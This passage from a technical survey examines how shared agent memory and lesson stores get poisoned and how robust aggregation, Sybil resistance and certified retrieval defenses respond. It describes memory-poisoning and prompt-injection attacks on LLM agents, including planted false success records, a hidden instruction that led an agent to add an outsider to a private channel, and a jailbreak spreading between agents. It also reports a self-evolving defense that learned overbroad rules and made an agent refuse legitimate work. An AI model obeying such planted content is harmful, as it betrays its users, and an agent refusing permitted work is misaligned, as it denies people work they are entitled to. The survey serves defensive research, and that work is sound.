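$$f_a + \sum_{s \in P} r_s .$$

The median or a majority vote is safe only if this sum stays below half of all reports. In the example, the page alone brings it to 600.

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated that an attack on Google's keyboard app would require 250 million phones, but the attacker in the example needs only one page that many agents consult.

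A curator should therefore count sources as well as agents. If the 400 correct agents relied on two other pages, 600 agents support the false claim, but only one of the three sources does. Counting only sources is also unsafe, because a malicious agent can invent sources and an attacker can publish the same claim on many pages. The curator also has to know what each agent read, which lessons usually omit.

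### Honest training on poisoned labels

The nearest equivalent in federated learning is a client that follows the protocol but trains on wrongly labelled data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an organisation that trains a spam filter on its users' email. Attackers who can't tamper with the software can still mark spam as legitimate, and the software trains on their labels. The paper proves that the plain mean can handle such clients better than robust rules do.

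The proof compares two distances. One, written $\xi$, is the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient. The other, $A$, is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the same average. A client that can send anything can make $A$ as large as it likes. Wrong labels have a limited effect, and Peng and colleagues prove a bound on $A$ for a simple classifier called softmax regression. If a fraction $\delta$ of the clients is poisoned, the error that remains after long training is of order

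$$\delta^2 A^2 \ \text{ with the mean, and } \ \rho^2 \xi^2 \ \text{ with a robust rule,}$$

where $\rho$ measures how far the rule's output can be from the honest average. No algorithm that is blind to the clients' identities can guarantee an error of lower order than $\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2)$.

When honest clients have very different data, $\xi$ is about as large as $A$, and the mean achieves this lowest possible order. The trimmed mean has an error of order $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$. Ignoring constant factors, the error with 10% of clients poisoned is $0.010\,\xi^2$ for the mean and $0.016\,\xi^2$ for the trimmed mean. With 40% poisoned, the errors are $0.16\,\xi^2$ and $4\,\xi^2$. The trimmed mean does worse because the poisoned clients are no more unusual than the honest ones, so trimming discards honest information without reliably removing the poison.

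The experiments used ten clients, one of which had reversed labels on its images of handwritten digits. When all clients had the same mix of digits, the simple classifier was clearly less accurate when trained with the mean than with the robust rules. When each client had only one digit, every method lost accuracy, but the mean lost the least. With neural networks and equally uneven data, the trimmed mean failed completely. The plain mean is therefore the better choice only if the poison has a limited effect and honest clients differ greatly.

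Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extended the analysis to networks without a server, in which each participant combines its own model with those of its neighbours. Given very different data, a weighted mean can beat robust rules in three situations:

- some honest participant has a larger share of poisoned neighbours than the network as a whole;
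- the honest participants are not all connected once the poisoned ones are left out;
- the honest participants have few connections among themselves, and some have many poisoned neighbours.

Even if only one participant in ten is poisoned, one of the three models that a participant with two neighbours combines may be poisoned. Similarly, a popular web page is one among millions, but it may be one of only two or three that an agent consults for a task.

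Honest contributors to lesson stores often differ, as the result requires. But the result also requires the poison to have a limited effect, and lesson stores don't meet that condition, because an agent reads a retrieved lesson whole and a single false sentence about backups can lead a company to lose its data. The result applies more directly to scores between 0 and 1, where no contributor can move the average far. If some agents have been misled but none is lying, and honest scores vary widely between teams, the mean may work better than the median.

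### Getting into memory through ordinary reading

Several experiments have measured how easily an honest agent takes in poisoned inputs. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) attacked a data-analysis agent that ran on GPT-4o and kept records of its successful work. The attacker could not edit this memory but could give the agent a document to read. The agent ran code it found in documents, and the code in this one created 110 records of supposed past successes. Of these, 100 described sound practice and 10 recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks.

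Srivastava and He then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. Its memory returned 48 records in total, and 23 of them (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the collection. The agent searched by wording and by embedding and used both sets of results, so a poisoned record only had to match a request in one way.

The figure is for retrieval only, and Srivastava and He do not report how often the agent then took a shortcut. The attacker also wrote the 100 sound records, so the test gives little evidence about competition from an established store.

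They propose a defense in which the agent cryptographically signs each record of a task it has completed successfully and ignores unsigned records. This would exclude records that a document had planted directly, but not poison passed on by an honest agent. An agent that followed bad advice from a page and still finished its task would sign the resulting lesson itself.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of attacks and distinguished four channels through which agents write to memory. An agent may store something when it follows an instruction in a text it reads, follows its standing instructions to save useful information, summarises a session that has become too long, or turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

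Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases. In each one, an agent reads material containing one poisoned text while it carries out a task. The researchers check whether the poison has entered its memory, then start a new session with a related request and check whether the poison affects the response. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "followed" is the share of stored poison that affected the later session.

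| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: followed | HERMES: stored | HERMES: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to remember something | Direct instruction | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Order that takes effect when the user agrees to something | Direct instruction | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated many times | Session summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
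| False fact | Standing instructions | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented past success | Standing instructions | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a task | New procedure | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Poison entered memory and affected the later session in about 5% of cases with OpenClaw and 43% with HERMES, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent learn from experience also make it easier to poison.

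The last three kinds of attack in the table contain no suspicious instruction. A prompt-injection detector based on a large language model caught 84% of attacks of the first three kinds but only 43% of attacks of the last three. An honest agent can therefore pass on a false fact without having been careless.

Dash and colleagues leave out memories shared by several users, so each agent in their tests poisoned only itself. A shared store would show the same entry to other agents. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that reusable procedures were more vulnerable overall than ordinary memories or the text of the current session. Lesson stores mainly share reusable procedures.

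### Copies that look like confirmation

MemoryDojo, the benchmark used to measure behavioral reach, tracks a single poisoned text through a series of tasks. It has 155 such series, set in an office, a bank, a travel service and Slack. In a second round of tests, Yang and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the text to suit each memory system. The table gives the results for the 93 series that stayed within one setting, run with GPT-5.6 Luna.

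| Memory system | Poison stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on in later tasks | Acted on after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Mem0 reduces each session to short facts, which may be why it often failed to store the poison. Graphiti nearly always stored the poison, but its searches return relations between things instead of full records, and these relations often omitted the poison.

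The poisoned entries also multiplied, because when an agent retrieved one and acted on it, the record of that session could produce new ones. Among later sessions that retrieved poison, 18 to 40% received at least some of it from entries written or altered after the original attack, and 37 to 63% did with the rewritten texts. Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries together can make an instruction look like established practice. A curator that ranks lessons by the number of sessions that support them would count these copies as independent confirmation.

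Existing memories gave some protection. When the agent's memory already held about 50 earlier conversations, the poison affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. But with Memora, the agent still did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45% of the series.

Rewriting by honest agents can also make poison harder to recognise. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 200 pairs of simulated discussions. The first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other. Some of the later agents saw only a running summary and the message they were answering. Summaries of the hostile discussions passed a standard check for toxic language, but agents that read them still wrote more toxic replies than agents in the matching constructive discussions.

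The paper calls this "memory laundering". Cleaning the text before summarising it greatly reduced the effect, while cleaning only the finished summary could leave it in place. The experiments concerned tone, so they don't show that false facts survive in the same way. But distilling a session into a lesson is also summarising, so a curator that sees only the finished lesson may be checking too late.

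Agents that share a store can keep passing a poisoned input from one to the next. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a 2024 simulation in which up to a million agents chatted in random pairs. A jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safety training, spread through these chats. Banning the first agent to carry the jailbreak would have had little effect once others carried it too.

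### A real incident and a harmful rule

An agent can also learn a harmful lesson from something that really happened. SED (Self-Evolving Defense), a security system, reviews an agent's sessions, and when it flags one as harmful, a language model writes a rule to prevent the same harm in future. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, used this process to make an agent refuse legitimate work.

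In a simulated Slack workspace, an agent read content containing a hidden instruction, obeyed it, and added an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly judged the session harmful. A sound rule would have barred the agent from following instructions in untrusted text to change a channel's membership. But the model often wrote a broader rule that treated membership changes themselves as unsafe.

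Before the incident, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people (five tasks, each repeated ten times). After a single incident, it completed 18. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and the original attack failed in all 60 attempts, so an operator who monitored only successful attacks would have thought the defense was working. In a second batch, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate requests, which suggests the size of the effect varies. Later harmless sessions raised the completion rate to about 60 to 65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

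The attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted it, so they had no incident to learn from. Noor and Jiang tested agents one at a time. In a shared store, a single susceptible agent could contribute the broad rule, and agents able to resist the attack would then follow the rule.

The rule has to be narrower. A ban or a check of sources would not solve this problem, because the evidence is genuine and the contributor is honest. Showing the model a similar but legitimate request while it wrote the rule raised the agent's success from 52% to 82%. Testing each new rule on automatically generated legitimate requests raised it to 88%. With another agent model, gpt-oss-120b, the tests helped less than the example.

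Even without an attacker, SED sometimes judged legitimate actions harmful, such as adding a colleague to a channel, and could then learn to prevent them. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happened.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study this kind of harm, which they call unintentional cross-user contamination, in agents that serve several users from shared state (*No Attacker Needed*). Suppose one of the company's teams records all amounts in thousands and tells its agent so. The agent contributes the lesson "amounts are in thousands" without naming the team. Another team's agent retrieves it and multiplies an invoice by 1,000. The instruction was correct for the first team, and banning that team would not prevent similar mistakes, so the store needs to record where each lesson applies.

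### Outside the laboratory

Researchers have also found this kind of weakness in products already in use. In the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco security researcher Idan Habler discusses a method called MemoryTrap. It compromised the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and let an attacker's content influence later sessions. The researchers disclosed the method, and it no longer works. Habler warns that a poisoned memory can also spread to other users and to subagents, which carry out parts of a task. MemoryTrap was a demonstration rather than a criminal attack, and Habler gives no figures for how far it spread.

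Criminals did not appear to be using memory poisoning widely in late 2026. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that it is still mainly researchers who demonstrate the technique and that organisations have time to prepare. Some use has probably occurred already. Dash and colleagues list reports about Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock as real-world incidents, and Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 Microsoft report on the manipulation of AI memory for profit.

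The lack of reported attacks is also weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary malware. Kasabji points out that an attack through a web page or email may leave no malicious program, stolen password or compromised account for security tools to find, and that an assistant may act on the planted information only weeks later.

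## What counts as one independent voice

Robust aggregation only works if the server counts contributors correctly. One poisoned page can lead hundreds of honest agents to make the same false report. An attacker can also register hundreds of agents and have them all make the same false report, which is called a *Sybil attack*. Each of the attacker's identities is a Sybil.

### Telling strangers apart

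*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term for an attack on networks in which strangers' computers store files or run calculations for each other. Keeping copies of a file on five computers protects it from a hostile owner only if the computers belong to different parties.

A member of such a network has three ways to find out whether two identities belong to different parties. It can ask a trusted authority, test the identities itself, or rely on other members to vouch for them. Douceur proved that testing and vouching fail except under conditions he considered unrealistic in a large network.

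A test of whether two members are separate parties has to demand something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and pass for 50 members. Everyone also has to take the test at once, because otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and collect any number of identities. Vouching doesn't help much, because if three recommendations are enough to join, three colluding members can admit as many invented ones as they like.

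Suppose a system tolerates a fraction $\varphi$ of bad identities, and each bad participant can present $g$ identities. Douceur put the share of bad participants the system can tolerate at $\varphi/g$. Under a majority rule, with ten identities per bad participant, that is 5%. The exact limit is about 9%, because the invented identities also increase the total number of identities, but this is still far below one half.

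A system may depend on an authority without its designers noticing. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified computers by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates them. A proposed change to internet addressing would have removed much of the protection this gave.

Whether a lesson store has a suitable authority depends on who runs it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations agree on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can issue the identities for its own store, so Douceur's argument does not apply there. A public store has to find an authority or make identities hard to obtain.

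### Fake clients in federated learning

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) showed how few Sybils an attacker may need. Ten honest clients, each with examples of only one digit, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. The attacker's Sybils had pictures of ones labelled as sevens.

| | No attack | One malicious client | Two Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
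| Ones classified as sevens | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy on ones | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on other digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Only one honest client had correctly labelled ones, so two Sybils outnumbered it even though ten of the twelve clients were honest.

Their defense, FoolsGold, gives less weight to clients that send similar updates. The server adds up everything client $i$ has sent so far, which gives a vector $H_i$, and compares it with every other client's. In its simplest form the client's weight is

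$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i}\, \cos(H_i, H_j).$$

The server then rescales the weights so that the most distinctive client gets a weight of 1, and finally pushes the other weights towards 0 or 1. It also corrects for honest clients that happen to resemble a Sybil. Unlike Krum, FoolsGold does not require the number of attackers as an input. It stopped an attack by 990 Sybils in a system with 10 honest clients, because adding Sybils makes their similarity easier to detect.

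FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because no other attacker was sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a defense against small numbers of attackers. They also describe how Sybils could disguise themselves in pairs. One adds random noise to its update and the other subtracts the same noise, so the updates look different but their sum stays the same.

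Shejwalkar and colleagues had argued that attackers could not afford to take over enough phones to matter. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, reply that nobody has to take over real phones, since free software can simulate many Android devices on one computer. Their fake clients have no genuine data and know only the shared model $\theta$ that the server sends them. The attacker picks a useless model $\theta'$, for example one with random parameters, and in every round each fake client sends

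$$\lambda(\theta' - \theta),$$

where $\lambda$ is a large number. The target never changes, so the effects of successive rounds add up. With 10% fake clients, this lowered accuracy on a dataset of purchases by 32% under the trimmed mean, although the server knew how many fake clients there were and trimmed accordingly. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places the attack at the simplest end of the range, since it needs so little knowledge and access.

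FoolsGold looks for fake clients that all send the same update, so it should catch this attack unless the clients add noise that cancels out.

### Honest agents with similar lessons

FoolsGold assumes that honest clients have sufficiently different data, but it still worked well in Fung and colleagues' experiments when all honest clients had the same mix of classes. The model misclassified fewer than 1% of the attacks' target images as the attacker intended, because each client trained on random samples, which made its updates vary. In another test, though, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest client because it resembled the attacker.

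Lessons may vary much less than updates. If twenty agents run the same model and meet the same error message, they may well write almost the same sentence about it. The better their sentences describe what happened, the more alike they are likely to be.

Suppose a curator applied FoolsGold's formula to the embeddings of five lessons. Four lessons come from honest agents and recommend running migrations first. Any two of them have a similarity of 0.85, so each starts with a weight of 0.15. The fifth lesson is false and worded quite differently. Its similarity to the others is 0.30, so its weight is at least 0.70. Rescaling raises the false lesson's weight to 1 and leaves the honest ones at 0.21 or less. FoolsGold's final step, at its standard setting, reduces the honest weights to zero. The curator would accept only the false lesson, because the four honest agents agreed with each other.

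Krum has the opposite weakness and can select an attacker's copies. Neither rule shows whether lessons are similar because they have the same author, because their authors run the same model, or because they are true.

### Different models, same mistakes

Checking identities removes forged voices, where one party uses several names, but not dependent voices, where separate parties tend to make the same mistakes.

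Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, notes that agents running the same language model are not independent judges. Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two collections. In the first, which covered 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if errors were random. In the second, which covered 349 models, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% if errors were random.

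Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One pair from two companies gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the pattern gives little reason to expect better models to be more independent.

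Shared errors also affect the curator. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A curator may similarly approve a false lesson because it would have made the same mistake.

A standard formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of additional voices. If $n$ voices are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$, their average is as precise as the average of

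$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent voices. The model judges in Acharya and colleagues' study had failures correlated at about 0.5. At that level, ten voices are worth 1.8 independent ones and 500 are worth 2.0. No number of additional voices would raise this above two.

Kim and colleagues' agreement rates are not correlations in this sense, so the formula cannot use them directly. Lessons may also be less correlated than exam answers, because agents see whether a command worked. But agents that guess at the cause of a failure are likely to make the same wrong guess.

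### What a false identity costs

Johnson proposes a system in which agents vote on entries in a shared knowledge base and each vote counts according to the voter's reputation. New identities have the minimum weight $w_{\min}$. A lemma with a sketched proof states that an attacker who creates $m$ identities gains additional influence of at most the order of

$$m \cdot w_{\min}.$$

This limits what each identity can do but not how many identities the attacker can create. If $w_{\min}$ is 0.05 and ten trusted agents have a weight of 1 each, 200 new identities can match their total weight. Johnson acknowledges that agent identities cost almost nothing to create, so the attacker may be able to outweigh the trusted agents.

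The system also bars newcomers from reviewing entries until they build a record, but Johnson calls the waiting period a weak barrier against a patient attacker. Once an identity earns promotion, its weight rises above the minimum and the bound no longer limits it. Johnson recommends charging operators for registration and limiting how quickly they can create identities.

Reputation may even reward agents that are not independent. In Johnson's system, agents gain reputation by voting for the winning side, so agents that share a mistaken belief could raise each other's standing. The most useful measure in his simulation was hiding votes until everyone had voted, which increased the proportion of good entries among accepted ones by more than eight percentage points. This prevents agents from copying each other's votes, but two copies of a model can still make the same error.

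*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied data from a real system where identities are easy to create. ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries where AI agents have identities and receive ratings. It launched in January 2026, and by mid-May the registries on three blockchains held more than 170,000 agents. Owners may not rate their own agents, but they can get around this by opening another account.

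| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score across a threshold of 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts could be traced to the same first source of funds. A shared source is only an indication, since an employer or a currency exchange might fund many honest reviewers. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing.

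One extra rating was typically enough to change an agent's score, because most agents had few ratings and the registry took their mean. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed mean and limiting the influence of each person or organisation behind the accounts. The limit is essential because a median alone does not stop Sybils.

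*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a rating system from the payments company Circle, uses payment records to make false support more expensive. It starts from the service providers that a buyer already pays, finds other buyers who pay those providers too, and looks at which new providers those buyers use. An attacker can't forge the buyer's own payments. It can pay itself through its own accounts for only the transaction fees, but those payments don't connect it to the buyer. To make that connection, it has to give real money to a provider the buyer already uses.

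In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20% of what the buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under a common method that counts shared customers. The absolute sums may still be small, because buyers in the whole dataset paid an average of about $37 each ($6.1 million across 162,882 buyers), and 20% of that is about $7.50.

A lesson store could likewise start from the reader's own experience, giving more weight to contributors whose earlier lessons had worked for that reader. An attacker could not forge a good record by inventing users, but could earn one by contributing good lessons first. Ramji and colleagues exclude the equivalent case by assuming that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already pays.

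### Choosing what to count

A curator could give one vote to each session, agent, account, operator, underlying model or original source. The same choice arises in any store that admits a lesson only after a minimum number of contributors have reported it.

| One vote per | What another vote costs an attacker | Honest evidence it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Session | One more run, or nothing if the store accepts invented records | None |
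| Agent | A copy of an existing agent | Repeated experience of one agent on different tasks |
| Account | A registration, sometimes for less than a cent | Differences between agents that share an account |
| Operator | A false or additional legal identity if an authority checks; otherwise the same as an account | Separate experience of teams within a large company |
| Underlying model | Access to another model, or a false statement about which one wrote the lesson | Experience of different operators who use the same model |
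| Original source | Another web page or an invented reference | Tests by agents that read the same source and then checked it for themselves |

Counting agents can exaggerate support even without fraud, because one owner can have many agents. On Ethereum, 1% of owner accounts held 58.5% of the agents registered under ERC-8004. Counting models instead can understate support. If most operators use the same few models, thousands of separate experiences count as only a handful of votes.

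Suppose several companies share a store containing the lesson "An interrupted migration is safe to run again." Operator A reports 500 sessions in which this worked, from 50 agents under five accounts, all using the same model. Operators B, C and D each report one session in which running the migration again duplicated customers' records. B uses the same model as A, while C and D both use a different one.

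| One vote per | Confirm | Deny |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 500 | 3 |
| Agent | 50 | 3 |
| Account | 5 | 3 |
| Operator | 1 | 3 |
| Underlying model, by majority of its sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Original source, counting each operator's database as one | 1 | 3 |

The formula for correlated voices gives A's 500 sessions a weight between one vote and 500, depending on how correlated their errors are. At a correlation of 0.1, the sessions are worth about ten independent voices and outweigh the three denials. At 0.9, they are worth 1.1. The two sides have equal weight at about 0.33. If all of A's sessions used one database with the same settings, they are strong evidence about that database but weak evidence about anyone else's, so a high correlation would be appropriate.

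Counting operators gives the more cautious answer here, but only if the store knows that B, C and D are separate. If anyone can register as an operator, one attacker could invent all three and overturn 500 honest reports. A store that cannot verify operators should not let three new accounts remove a well-supported lesson, though it could show their warning next to the lesson until someone investigates.

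The investigation may find that everyone is right. A's migration tool might undo an interrupted change before starting again, while the tools at B, C and D do not. The lesson should then state which kind of tool it applies to. The curator can learn this from the session records, but not from a count of votes.

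## Isolating contributions before combining them

Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean work directly on the contributions, and their guarantees limit how far the result can move. Another approach is to have each contribution, or each group of contributors, produce its own complete answer, and then take a vote. A malicious contributor can make its own answer as bad as it likes, but it controls only one vote. The guarantee concerns the answer, so this approach doesn't need a measure of distance between contributions. By contrast, the embedding-space certificate of Tan and colleagues limits an angle but doesn't guarantee what the model will answer.

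### Training many models instead of one

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) proposed ensemble federated learning. The server picks $k$ of the $n$ clients at random, trains a model with those clients alone, and repeats this with new random groups. Each model then predicts a label for an input, and the ensemble outputs the most common label.

Suppose $m$ clients are malicious. A model is safe if its group contains none of them, which is true of a share $\binom{n-m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ of all possible groups. In the worst case, every other model switches its vote from the winning label $y$ to the runner-up $z$. Each switch takes a vote from one label and gives it to the other, so it reduces the lead by two votes. If $p_y$ and $p_z$ are the two labels' shares of the vote without an attack, the result cannot change as long as

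$$p_y - p_z > 2\left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right).$$

Cao and colleagues proved that no better limit is possible without further assumptions about how the models are trained. They tested the method on handwritten digits with 1,000 clients and 500 models, each trained with 10 of the clients. If 20 clients are malicious, about 18% of the possible groups of 10 contain at least one of them, so the winning label needs a lead of 37 percentage points. The correct label had that lead for 88% of the test images. This *certified accuracy* is a lower limit on accuracy, whatever the 20 clients do. Plain federated averaging was more accurate without an attack, but a single malicious client can replace its model, which reduces its certified accuracy to zero.

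The ensemble's certified accuracy fell to zero at 61 malicious clients. With that many, 47% of the possible groups contain at least one malicious client, and the required lead is about 94 points. Even if all 500 models agree, they are too small a sample of the possible groups to establish a lead that large. With smaller groups, the ensemble would tolerate more malicious clients, but models trained with fewer clients are less accurate.

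The certificate also covers backdoors, because it assumes nothing about the attack. But it applies only to inputs on which the models clearly agree. If only a few honest clients have photographs of Southwest planes, most groups will include none of those clients, and the models may not agree on the right label.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also divides the clients into groups, trains one model per group and takes a vote. If the groups don't overlap, each malicious client can spoil only one vote.

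### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to retrieval-augmented generation. Its defense, RobustRAG, has the language model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately. A prompt injection in one passage can determine the answer drawn from that passage, but the injection is not in the model's input when it processes the others.

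The votes are easiest to count when the question is multiple-choice. Of ten passages, suppose eight lead to answer A and one to answer B, while the last says nothing relevant and the model abstains. An attacker who replaces three of the eight turns 8 to 1 into 5 to 4, and A still wins. Replacing a fourth makes it 4 to 5. In general, if A has $a$ votes and B has $b$, replacing $f$ passages leaves at worst $a-f$ against $b+f$. A is safe if

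$$a - f > b + f, \quad\text{or}\quad a - b > 2f .$$

The lead in the example is 7, which is more than 2 × 3 but less than 2 × 4.

An attacker who can only add passages has less power, because the new ones push out the lowest-ranked passages and leave the rest unchanged. Xiang and colleagues count the votes of the passages that would remain and require the winning answer to lead by more than $f$. If the abstaining passage ranks last, for example, one added passage changes the count to 8 to 2, whereas replacing a passage could make it 7 to 2. They tested this with the model Mistral 7B on multiple-choice questions from the RealtimeQA dataset. With one corrupted passage in ten, certified accuracy was 71% if the attacker could only add a passage and 59% if it could replace one. Without an attack, the vote was right 81% of the time.

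Free-form answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings. RobustRAG has two ways to combine them:

- *Keywords.* A program extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps the common ones. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages. If all ten passages yield an answer, a keyword has to occur in at least two of them, so a single corrupted passage cannot introduce a new one.
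- *Token probabilities.* The model writes a single answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each passage separately, it calculates how likely every possible next token is, and a program adds up these probabilities. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one added passage can raise a token's total by at most 1.

To certify the keyword method, Xiang and colleagues list every set of keywords that the attacker could cause the program to keep. They have the model answer from each set and record the worst answer. These are their results for free-form answers to RealtimeQA questions, again with Mistral 7B and one added passage among ten:

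| Defense | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under prompt injection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 0% | 5% | 66% |
| Keywords | 71% | 38% | 72% | 15% |
| Token probabilities | 62% | 37% | 57% | 5% |

Certified accuracy is far below the accuracy measured under prompt injection because it allows for any attack, including ones nobody has invented. Certified accuracy reached zero when half of the passages were corrupted.

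In both methods, a fixed program does the counting, and the model never reads one passage while judging another. RobustRAG therefore largely prevents contributions from instructing the aggregator, which they can do when a language model merges lessons.

### Keeping the largest consistent set

A list of keywords loses much of what a long answer contains. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to trust. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked documents if there is a tie. The language model reads those documents together and answers the question.

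The comparison of the methods used GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, one containing a prompt injection. A language model graded the biographies from 0 to 100.

| Method | Questions: no attack | Questions: top document attacked | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: lowest-ranked document attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 77% | 49% | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71% | 68% | 61.2 | 61.4 |
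| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 80.1 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG thus avoids most of the loss in quality, but its guarantee is weaker. If the contradiction detector makes no errors and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the largest consistent set contains exactly the honest documents. For an imperfect detector, the theorem assumes that at most one fifth of the documents are malicious and the detector's errors are rare and independent. The chance of admitting a malicious document then shrinks quickly as the number of documents grows.

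These conditions are demanding. With eight honest documents, they allow the detector to wrongly flag at most about 6% of honest pairs as contradictory, and this limit falls as documents are added. Shen and colleagues report that their detector is wrong about 9% of the time on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests also count other mistakes, so the comparison is rough, but the theorem may not cover the system they built. The detector's errors are probably not independent either, because the same malicious answer is part of every comparison, and wording that hides one contradiction may hide them all. The simulation results are more encouraging. With ten documents and false contradictions in 5% of honest pairs, malicious documents rarely got through unless there were more than about three.

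For larger collections, Shen and colleagues draw small random samples of documents, favouring those with a high rank, and apply the same method to the answers from these samples. If malicious documents hold 10% of the total weight, a sample of two is clean with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. With 20 samples, the probability that most are clean is at least 97.86%. But in the experiments with 50 documents, the top-ranked document alone had about 10% of the weight, so a single malicious document in that position would account for the whole 10%. Search engines have spent decades making the top rank hard for attackers to reach. A lesson store typically ranks lessons by their similarity to the task, so a contributor can write a lesson to rank highly.

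### Drawing random entries from an agent's memory

In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) studied an agent whose users share one memory. Like the defense Srivastava and He proposed, the system ignores unsigned entries. This does not stop a user from poisoning the memory through their own sessions, because the agent records and signs them.

To limit such users, the system retrieves 20 entries, draws five at random, and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times and takes a vote. If one of the 20 entries is poisoned, each draw includes it with probability 5/20 = 0.25. The attacker needs three of the five draws, so the chance of success is at most

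$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.25^{\,i}\,0.75^{\,5-i} \approx 10.4\%.$$

The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials on questions about company policies and similar matters, compared with 93 to 100% without the defense.

The protection weakens quickly if the attacker gets more entries retrieved. By the same formula, the limit is 40% with two poisoned entries and 68% with three. Sharma did not test these cases with 20 retrieved entries. He argues that random draws are better than fixed groups of passages like RobustRAG's, because a persistent attacker could plant an entry in every group. But the same attacker can also plant enough entries to appear in most of the draws.

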